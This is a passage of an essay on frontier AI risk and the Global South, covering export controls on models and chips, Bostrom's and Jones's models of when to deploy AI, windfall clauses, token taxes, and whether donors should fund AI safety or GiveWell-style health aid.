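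Indonesian commentator Tuhu Nugraha argues in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* that most developing countries get less warning of a new danger, can't test the model themselves, and have no part in deciding how much risk is acceptable. He wants them to pool information about threats to their banks, power grids and identity systems. This would be fairly cheap, because a country can act on a warning about a flaw without having the model that found it.

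Releasing Mythos to everyone in April would probably have been worse for poor countries. Low-income countries have very few teams that respond to cyberattacks, so criminals would have learned to use the model long before most hospitals there did. The stronger objection is to who was given access and how little help came with it. Ee and Kraprayoon write that hospitals, water companies and ports need tools made for their systems, and engineers to install them, before a powerful model is of much use. They want governments to pay for this and extend the help to allies abroad, but a poor country that isn't an American ally would need another sponsor.

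### Export controls on models and chips

The June interruption showed that the US government, as well as Anthropic, can withdraw access. On 12 June the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials seemed to be worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

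About 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 a few days before the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

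For 19 days, neither a Danish company nor a Malawian one could use Fable 5. Next time, a rich country's government may be able to negotiate an exception or pay for a substitute, while a Malawian clinic that relied on a single American model might have to go back to paper.

Chip controls affect middle-income countries more than the poorest. The United States introduced its 2022 rules mainly to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces. In January 2025 the Biden administration planned to limit most countries, including India, to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over the following two years. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips would not have counted towards the limit. The Trump administration dropped the plan that May, before companies had to comply.

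A limit like that would have mattered a great deal to India, since a single American supercomputer had 200,000 chips, but hardly at all to Malawi, which can't afford 1,700. Chip controls might reduce catastrophic risk by keeping the number of frontier developers small enough to supervise. But the United States has so far done little to supervise its own developers, so other countries are giving up chips for a benefit that depends on American laws that don't yet exist.

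### Why people with less to lose might want AI sooner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the harm from delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is easy to overlook. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The paper considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for other work.

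In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence works, it stops ageing, and everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance of failure, so any risk below about 97 percent qualifies. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

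The choice is usually about when to launch, and waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer. Bostrom works out the best delay as

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch now. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The formula then gives these delays for people with different life expectancies:

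| Risk if launched today | 20 years left | 40 years left | 50 years left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 4.3 years | 9.4 years | 11.2 years |
| 80% | 8.8 years | 13.8 years | 15.6 years |

Someone who expects to die soon should therefore want AI sooner. Bostrom argues that poor people should too, because they have less to lose and more to gain. The best launch date for the world also moves earlier if policy gives extra weight to the worst-off, as many philosophers think it should.

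He also considers the objection that people in poor countries are younger and so might have more years left. He replies that their youth narrows the difference but doesn't close it. This doesn't seem right for Malawi and Japan. A typical Malawian is some 30 years younger than a typical Japanese person and can expect about 50 more years of life, compared with fewer than 40 in Japan. Judged by remaining years alone, Malawians should be willing to wait longer than Japanese people. The arguments about low incomes and about sick people, of whom Malawi has many, still stand.

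In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety work goes faster once researchers have the finished system to study. The best policy in these models is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before wide use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause comes late because a month of testing is most useful then.

All this assumes that the cure reaches everybody. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more but doesn't pursue the question, a serious omission for a Malawian. If she has only a 1 percent chance of getting the treatment and otherwise lives her usual 40 years, a successful launch gives her an average of 53.6 years, and she should accept a risk of death of up to 25 percent. The limit is still very high because even a tiny chance of 1,400 years adds so much to the average. Most people would refuse a one-in-four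 chance of death for a one-in-a-hundred chance of a very long life, and Bostrom accepts that many people's preferences are more cautious than a simple count of years implies. When he allows for this, the recommended delays are somewhat longer.

### Growth against survival

The economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about income in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his basic example, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction in each year of use. People can switch it off for good at any time and keep what they have gained, and they must decide how long to run it.

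The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption to an average American. As she gets richer, a year of life becomes worth more to her relative to more spending, and she should stop when it is worth ten times her consumption, because 10 percent growth is ten times the 1 percent risk. The table gives Jones's results for her and then applies his formula to someone a quarter as rich:

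| When income doubles, an extra dollar is worth | Average American | Someone a quarter as rich |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half as much | 40 years, 33% chance of extinction | 54 years, 42% |
| A quarter as much | 4.5 years, 4% | 18 years, 17% |

The poorer person runs AI for longer in both cases because she benefits more from extra consumption. According to Bostrom's summary of the paper, both people should accept far more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

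But in the example, she gets the same 10 percent growth as the American. In the better of the IMF's two scenarios for sub-Saharan Africa, AI adds less than half a percentage point a year to growth. At that rate, she shouldn't run AI at all if the annual risk is 1 percent, under either assumption about money. So a low income is a reason to accept the danger only if the growth reaches people with low incomes.

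The formula also fails for the very poorest. In the second row, it gives a negative value to the life of anyone who consumes less than a seventh of what an average American does, which includes nearly everyone in Malawi. Jones set his numbers for rich countries, but anyone who uses this kind of model to say what the poor should want has to check that it gives their lives a positive value.

### What a year's delay would cost

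A simpler sum avoids putting a value on anyone's income. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 1 million deaths a year among the 6.8 billion people of the Global South. Delaying it by a year costs 1 million lives, and lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 68 million on average. The delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance by 1 million divided by 6.8 billion, or about 0.015 percentage points:

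| Deaths prevented each year in the Global South | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million | 0.015 percentage points |
| 10 million | 0.15 percentage points |
| 50 million | 0.7 percentage points |

Bostrom's daily figure implies about 62 million deaths worldwide each year. Roughly 50 million of them occur in the Global South, so the last row would require AI that ends death there almost overnight. One million is closer to what a malaria cure and a few other advances might achieve.

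Whether a year's delay could lower the risk enough to be justified depends on how large the risk is. If the risk is 10 percent, a year of safety work would have to remove only about a fourteenth of it to justify delay, even in the last row. If it is 0.1 percent, no reduction in risk could justify losing 50 million lives a year, because there isn't that much risk to remove. If delay meant losing 1 million lives a year, a year of safety work would have to remove about a seventh of that 0.1 percent risk. People who disagree about delay may therefore agree on the ethics and disagree only about these two numbers.

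In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even higher risks. They might respond to better safety methods by launching sooner, which would offset part of the safety gain. An AI company's board could therefore agree to a shorter delay than would be best for everybody.

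This calculation is based on the assumption that a delay makes AI safer. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail. Development might move to less careful companies or into secret military projects. Chips could keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance suddenly afterwards. Pausing too early might use up the political support for a later, more useful pause. He is more favourable to a leading company using its head start for extra testing, since that needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months long.

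A pause in training new models would also leave the existing ones in use. Nurses in Nairobi could keep the tool that catches their mistakes, and farmers could keep their weather forecasts. The table should therefore include only deaths that stronger AI would prevent and present AI can't. Many people in poor countries die of illnesses that doctors already know how to treat, so some of those deaths could be prevented during a pause without any AI.

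Another objection is that the sum counts only deaths among people now alive. If future generations count, extinction is far worse and a delay is easier to justify. A delay is also easier to justify if haste could lead to a lasting dictatorship, which could be terrible without killing most people. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic wrote that a count of life-years like Bostrom's had almost no relevance to policy because it assumed away most moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend this way of counting as the whole truth, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. That seems fair, and the table should be read the same way, as one part of a fuller view.

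Faster sharing could make up for some of the delay caused by a pause. African patients waited years for HIV drugs. If a new drug usually takes ten years to reach poor countries, a one-year pause would make it eleven. But if governments also cut the usual ten-year wait to nine, patients would get the drug no later than they would have without the pause.

### Access in return for safety commitments

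Poor countries could get AI services or compute in return for helping to keep AI safe. The usual precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check, and in return were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. Under an AI version, a country might get subsidised access to strong models if it registered its advanced chips, reported incidents and banned unsafe training in its data centres. AI companies, or the governments that wanted these promises kept, would pay for the subsidy.

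No general agreement of this kind exists. The closest deals have been with rich countries. In November 2025 the United States allowed state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each, on condition that they followed strict security and reporting rules. The buyers paid for the chips, and the rules were mainly meant to stop the technology leaking to China. Glasswing's partners also have to meet security requirements, but a country can't join by promising to behave well.

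India's promise not to train a dangerous model could be valuable in negotiations, because India might one day host frontier training. The same promise from Malawi would be worth little, since Malawi couldn't train such a model anyway. Malawi could do better by negotiating as part of a bloc, or if rich countries offered AI access to every country that joined, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did with civilian nuclear technology. The deal would still be a poor one if a country could lose its access overnight, and a free model is of little use to a clinic without electricity.

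### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies sign binding contracts to give away part of any enormous profits. A company would sign while such profits were still unlikely, when the promise costs it little. Its shareholders would pay if the profits came.

Suppose a company promises 20 percent of any annual profit above 1 percent of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the company would owe nothing until its profit passed $1.2 trillion. If it made a profit of $1.5 trillion, it would owe $60 billion, or about $9 for each person in the Global South. That is 4 percent of the profit, but it would be a large addition to foreign aid.

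No leading AI company is known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and gave anything above the cap to the non-profit that controlled the company. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and said it would spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. This spending could serve both aims, but the foundation decides where the money goes and is not obliged to give any of it to poor countries.

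The clause might make AI slightly safer by reducing the reward for winning a race. But giving up 20 percent of profits above $1.2 trillion is unlikely to slow any developer down. The money would arrive only if AI went very well, so it can't pay for precautions now or help the victims of an AI catastrophe.

### Taxes on AI use

Governments could also tax AI directly. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on the tokens that models read and write. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10 percent, the AI company would pay 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer is. The tax would apply only to sales to final users, so a company that sells a chatbot to another business would not pay it on that sale. Small AI companies would be exempt.

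A token tax is attractive to poor countries because the money goes where people use AI. An ordinary profit tax mostly benefits the country where a company reports its profits, and companies can shift profits to tax havens. Under a token tax, Kenya could collect revenue when people there use an American model running in Virginia.

The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens and report the tax. A dishonest AI company might report too few, and hidden reasoning (text a model produces before it answers) is hard to count from outside. If an outside check failed, the government could charge a standard amount for that type of model, and if that failed too, auditors could inspect the system itself. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out how to do the first two, so for now the tax would need full inspections, which companies will resist to protect their secrets. Anyone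 who runs a downloaded model on their own machines would avoid the tax.

How much the tax raises also depends on what people pay. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annual revenue run rate of $105 billion in August. If 1 percent of that came from final users in the World Bank's two lowest income groups, a 10 percent tax on it would raise about $105 million a year, or less than 3 cents for each person in those countries. The tax would raise nothing from free chatbots, which many poor people use. Rich countries would collect most of the money and keep it unless they agreed to share it.

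The company sends in the money but may pass the cost on to its customers. Irwin and colleagues warn that higher prices could push out people who can barely afford AI now. The same sentence also takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so a single rate per token could cost a Yoruba speaker more than an English speaker. Irwin and colleagues suggest separate rates for different languages.

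Irwin and colleagues name no country that has adopted a token tax. The closest existing measure is the ordinary value added tax that Kenya, Nigeria and many other countries charge on foreign digital services. A special tax on AI would probably meet more resistance. When European countries taxed large digital companies, which were mostly American, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries could resist such threats better than a single country, and cite the EU's success in passing its AI law.

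A token tax by itself would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Irwin and colleagues designed it to address lost jobs and lost tax revenue, which they think AI safety researchers neglect. A government could also use the tax to improve safety by charging a lower rate for models that pass independent safety tests, or by spending some of the revenue on people who can respond when an AI agent hacks a hospital.

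## Whether the injustice makes AI risk a priority for people focused on the global poor

People who give money to help the global poor have to choose what to fund now, without waiting for a token tax or a windfall clause. According to step 5 of the argument, they should make reducing AI risk a priority because the imbalance is unjust. But they could reach the same conclusion just by counting lives, without considering injustice.

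### Counting lives

Suppose spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. About 6.8 billion people live in the Global South, so the money saves 680,000 of them on average, at about $1,500 each. If it lowers the chance by a tenth as much, each life costs about $15,000.

GiveWell, an American research organisation, looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives these average costs for the grants it directed from 2022 to 2024:

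| Programme | Cost per life saved |
| --- | --- |
| Vitamin A supplements for young children | $3,500 |
| Preventive malaria medicine for children | $4,000 |
| Cash for parents in northern Nigeria who have their babies vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Mosquito nets | $5,500 |

If saving a life costs $5,000, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To match that, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 0.003 percentage points. This comparison does not depend on who profits from AI or who has a say over it.

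The answer depends on whom the donor wants to help. Less than a tenth of the world's people live in low-income countries, so a donor who counts only them would pay at least $12,000 for each life saved, even at the more hopeful figure. Counting years of life instead of lives would also favour GiveWell's charities somewhat, because they mostly save small children, while extinction would kill people of all ages.

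The figure of 680,000 is also an average of two outcomes. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, the money makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and in the remaining case it saves everybody. Someone who pays for enough nets can be nearly certain of saving some children. Some donors think only the average matters, but others would rather be fairly sure of saving a few people than take a tiny chance of saving everyone.

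### What a billion dollars of safety work buys

Nobody knows how much $1 billion of safety work lowers the risk, and published guesses are very far apart.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, once estimated that an extra $100 million a year could cut the risk from AI by about 1 percent. Toby Ord puts that risk at 10 percent over the next century. If the spending had to continue for 30 years, the total of $3 billion would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points and save lives in the Global South for about $440 each. But if the catastrophe came late in the century, many of the people saved would be people who are not yet born, so a donor who cares only about people alive now should count fewer lives.

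Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* implies a much higher cost per life saved. They list measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They think these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, though 0.5 is their better guess. If everyone were equally likely to die in such a catastrophe, the package would save lives in the Global South for about $98,000 each with a 0.1-point reduction, or $20,000 each with a 0.5-point reduction.

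Prevention is about 12 times cheaper than nets by one estimate and up to 18 times more expensive by the other. The estimates cover different work, since most of Shulman and Thornley's budget would go to work on pandemics. Their budget includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, but they don't estimate the effect of that spending separately. To be as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, that $10 billion would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points.

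The example's figure of 0.01 points per $1 billion is no better supported. People who fund work on existential risk have discussed it as a standard that projects should meet, which doesn't show that any project does. Later spending will probably also achieve less than the first $1 billion, because funders try to pick the best projects first. Some supporters of safety work guess that returns could fall by a factor of 10 to 100.

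Safety spending can backfire. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million, hoping to influence how safely it developed AI. OpenAI is now one of the companies racing to build AI, and people still disagree about whether the grant did more good than harm.

### What injustice adds

Most people think a duty not to harm others is stricter than a duty to help them. If building frontier AI wrongs Malawians, then Americans who invest in AI companies, or who vote for governments that leave those companies unsupervised, may owe Malawians more than charity. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for many of Coefficient Giving's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic. On this view, he may have a duty to make AI safer that a nurse in Nairobi doesn't have, even if both give to charity.

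But this duty mainly concerns how people use their shares and votes. An investor can press the company to accept outside checks, and a citizen can campaign for a law, without taking money away from a malaria charity.

Rich countries may have harmed the poor in other ways, such as through unfair trade rules and carbon emissions. If so, paying for clinics and flood defences is also a matter of justice, and the stricter duty applies to both causes.

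Even if the stricter duty favoured only AI safety, it might not change the choice. Suppose a donor gives twice as much weight to preventing a death for which she would share the blame. Safety work would then need to lower the chance of extinction by 0.0015 percentage points per $1 billion instead of 0.003. This factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty in cost, where estimates differ by a factor of more than 200, so the injustice would change the choice only if aid and safety work were already close in cost-effectiveness.

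Injustice also affects who should pay. If a factory poisons a river, its owners should pay to clean it up, and few people would expect a charity for the villagers downstream to do so. By the same reasoning, AI companies should pay for making AI safe, which is a reason for people who work for the global poor to spend their money on other things. They might still have to step in if the companies refuse, just as a passer-by should pull a child out of a pond even if somebody else pushed her in.

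A donor who wouldn't pay for AI safety research might still sensibly pay for a campaign to make AI companies fund it, which may be much cheaper. Suppose, using invented numbers, that $1 billion of safety work would save 68,000 people in the Global South. GiveWell's charities could save that many for about $340 million, so the donor should not fund the safety work herself. But a $10 million campaign to make the companies spend the $1 billion would be worth it if it had more than a 3 percent chance of success, as long as the companies' money came from their shareholders and not from aid.

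Finally, someone who objects to exclusion might want to give Malawians a say, and not just lower the risk on their behalf. A grant to a safety researcher in California could make Malawians safer without giving them any influence. Training Malawian negotiators would give them some, but it might not make anyone safer, since several developing countries have argued at the UN for fewer limits on AI. A donor who judges grants only by lives saved gives no weight to that influence, and so will always choose the researcher if that grant saves more people.

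### The case for direct aid

Donors to direct aid can find out whether it works. GiveWell rates the evidence for mosquito nets, malaria medicine and cash incentives for vaccination as exceptionally strong. Surveyors visit homes to check whether families still have their nets and use them, and donors can move their money if a programme fails. But donors to AI safety won't know whether they helped, even if humanity is still here in 2040.

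The results are also large. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* estimates that the programmes GiveWell funded that year will save about 86,000 lives. GiveWell directed $427 million in total, or about $5,000 per life saved, even counting grants that had other aims.

These programmes are urgent because more than four million young children die every year in low- and middle-income countries. About seven in eight of them would survive if children there died at the same rate as in rich countries. Safe AI in 2035 would come too late to help a child who dies of malaria this year. In early 2025, cuts to foreign aid froze payments and ended some health projects, and GiveWell approved 25 grants worth $53 million in response.

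Fear of AI is also a poor reason to save fewer children. Suppose malaria medicine saves a child who would normally live another 60 years, and there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone ten years from now. She would still live another 55 years on average, so saving her is only about 8 percent less valuable.

Rich countries also have selfish reasons to prevent an AI catastrophe, but few to prevent malaria in Malawi. Shulman and Thornley estimate that Americans have about a 1 percent chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident. Lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 181,500 American lives on average.

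When the US Department of Transportation decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost, it values each life at about $11.8 million, with a lower estimate of $7 million. Even at $7 million, and after a discount for waiting ten years, Shulman and Thornley value the American lives their package would be expected to save at $646 billion. The package would cost $400 billion, so it would be worth it for the United States even if only American lives counted. It still looks expensive to a donor who can save a child for $5,000, so perhaps donors should leave preventing catastrophes to the US government and spend their money on people whom that government has little reason to help.

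### Why self-interest pays for too little safety

The usual reply is that safety is a public good. A country that makes AI safer pays the whole cost of a benefit that people everywhere share. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious estimate, the United States would not gain enough to justify paying for it alone, but a group of countries that split the bill would. Each country may also wait for another to pay. AI companies have the same problem, because a company that delays a model to test it loses sales to its rivals.

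This is a good reason for a treaty, but it doesn't show that aid donors should pay for the safety measures America doesn't fund. Americans are about one in 25 of the world's people, so a measure that saves one American from a global catastrophe saves about 25 people worldwide. If the American government paid up to $11.8 million to save each American life, it would fund safety measures until they cost about $470,000 per person saved worldwide. A donor could save more than 90 children for that amount through GiveWell's charities.

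Donors can hope to find cheaper ways to prevent a catastrophe because, as Shulman and Thornley argue, the American government spends far less on prevention than even its own interest would justify. While that remains true, a modest grant to test models or draft a law might do a lot of good. If the government started to spend what they recommend, people focused on the global poor would probably do better to go back to funding malaria programs.

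Urgency is also a weaker reason to favor aid than it seems, because if companies build dangerous AI within ten years, money for safety is useful only before then, and both causes have a deadline. Some valuable work is hard to measure in advance. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) contrasts GiveWell's safer grants with Coefficient Giving's own riskier grants for policy and research. Coefficient Giving funds both.

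### What aid funders have done

Coefficient Giving funds both aid and work on the dangers of AI, and it expanded both in 2026. In July it raised its planned giving for that year to programmes that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion. One recent grant paid for teams to take vaccines to children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who had received few or none.

The funder chose to spend more now mainly because it expects much more money for such programmes in future and wants to fill the gaps while saving lives is still cheap. Progress in AI was a secondary reason. If AI goes well, the world might become so rich that poor people need less aid later, which makes it sensible to spend sooner. So the prospect of powerful AI led this funder to spend more on vaccines and nets, as well as on AI safety. It describes the $1 billion as a one-off increase and warns that the future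 money may never arrive.

GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell had committed over $400 million by the middle of the year, almost as much as in all of 2025. As its budget grows, GiveWell has to accept less effective programmes. It lowered its minimum standard in 2026, and the weakest programme it now accepts does about a quarter less good per dollar than the weakest one before. If aid becomes less effective as it grows, AI safety will have a lower standard to meet.

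A much smaller scheme, Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, deals with AI and poverty together. It offered $10 million to $30 million, or 1 to 3 percent of what GiveWell's programmes will get. Its example projects include tax systems that can cope if AI reduces wages, and facilities for clinical trials in case AI discovers drugs faster than poor countries can test and approve them. The scheme leaves extinction and other catastrophes to a separate fund, and it doesn't pay for AI tools.

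The Gates Foundation has concentrated on tools:

- In January 2026 it and OpenAI promised $50 million in money, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports.
- In February it joined two other foundations in a $60 million programme to test AI health tools. Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) cites a study that found 86 randomised trials of such tools from 2018 to 2023, only four of them in low- and middle-income countries.
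- In May it announced a $200 million partnership with Anthropic, mostly for health in those countries. Quartz (2026) reports that the foundation will give grants and Anthropic will give usage credits and staff time.

All three are about making AI useful to poor people rather than preventing a catastrophe. The AI companies may also benefit, since a clinic that gets used to a free product could become a paying customer.

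Some people in the effective altruism movement want aid groups to plan for a world that AI has transformed. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a forum post, argues that every project should be able to survive such a change. One reader replied that malaria and poverty are causing suffering now. *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people*, another post, applies the idea to deworming, which donors fund partly because treated children may earn more decades later. If AI makes everyone rich by then, the extra earnings will matter less. A commenter answered that new technology has often taken a long time to help the poor, so aid groups need to know when AI will raise the incomes of the people they serve, not just when somebody will build it. The case for saving children's lives depends much less on that forecast than the case for deworming does.

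### What people in poor countries want

Surveys provide little evidence that people in poor countries want aid money spent on preventing an AI catastrophe, though few surveys have covered the question. Afrobarometer asks people in more than 30 African countries which problems their governments should deal with first. Jobs, health and the cost of living usually rank near the top.

In 2019 the research group IDinsight asked about 2,000 people in poor areas of Kenya and Ghana to weigh saving lives against raising incomes. The respondents put more weight on saving lives than GiveWell's staff had, and they valued young children's lives more than adults'. This supports funding malaria medicine over schemes that mainly raise incomes, including many uses of AI. It would also support funding efforts to prevent extinction if donors could show that their money helped prevent it.

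People in some developing countries are more hopeful about AI than people in rich ones. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 80 percent of Indonesians thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of Americans. But Indonesia is an upper-middle-income country, and Ipsos surveys people mostly online, so it misses the poorest.

Many people have also heard little about AI. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that only 12 percent of Kenyans and 14 percent of Indians had heard or read a lot about it, compared with around half of Americans. People who have never heard that AI might kill them can't be expected to ask for protection from it, and donors already pay for protection against diseases that villagers have never heard of. However, if part of the injustice is that outsiders decide which risks the poor must live with, a donor who ignores poor people's priorities does something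 similar. It would cost little to tell people in Malawi what each option might achieve and how uncertain the figures for AI are, then ask them which they would choose.

### Four uses of the money

A donor could pay for direct aid, access to AI, better government in poor countries or the prevention of a catastrophe. Each would respond to a different part of the complaint about frontier AI:

| Use | Example | Complaint it answers | Evidence that it works |
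| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct aid | Malaria medicine | None directly | Many good trials |
| Access to AI | Software that warns nurses of mistakes | Unfair share of the benefits | A few trials, with mixed results |
| Governance capacity | Trained regulators and negotiators | Exclusion from decisions | Little |
| Catastrophe prevention | Safety research and laws on testing | Exposure to danger | Mostly guesses |

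Direct aid, such as mosquito nets, has by far the best evidence but does the least about AI, because it doesn't give recipients a share of OpenAI's profits or a say over its models.

*What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), by the research group Rethink Priorities, suggests that AI is most promising against problems that come from a country's climate and geography, such as tropical diseases, drought and unreliable weather forecasts. But bad government and the loss of factory work may do more to keep countries poor, and AI could make both worse. The group advises funders to pay for trained staff and working clinics along with the software, and to require the same evidence for an AI project as for any other. By that standard, access to AI has to compete with malaria medicine for funding, and so far only a few AI tools are supported by good trials.

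Funding governance capacity could help with several problems at once, because officials who understand AI could protect workers, negotiate with AI companies and respond when an AI agent attacks a bank. But Rethink Priorities warns that technology can't replace political will. A government that wants to silence its critics might use the same training and equipment to watch them. Donors would therefore have to choose countries carefully, and the people who most need better government may live in the countries where this funding would do the most harm.

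Catastrophe prevention could save far more lives than the other three, or it could save none. It is a strong candidate for a donor who thinks $1 billion can lower the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, but a weak one if the donor thinks the reduction is a hundred times smaller. The evidence doesn't rule out either estimate.

A funder with $1 billion can reasonably pay for both malaria medicine and AI safety research, because the best projects in each field run out as spending grows. Splitting the money also protects the funder against being badly wrong about one field, though Coefficient Giving's own executives disagree about how much that should count. Someone with $100 has no such reason to split it, because the gift is too small to use up the best opportunities in either field.

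Donors can switch causes more easily than workers can. A malaria expert who has spent 20 years learning how to get medicine to remote villages can't quickly become an AI researcher. Even if an extra dollar would do more good in AI safety, she might still save more people by continuing to work on malaria.
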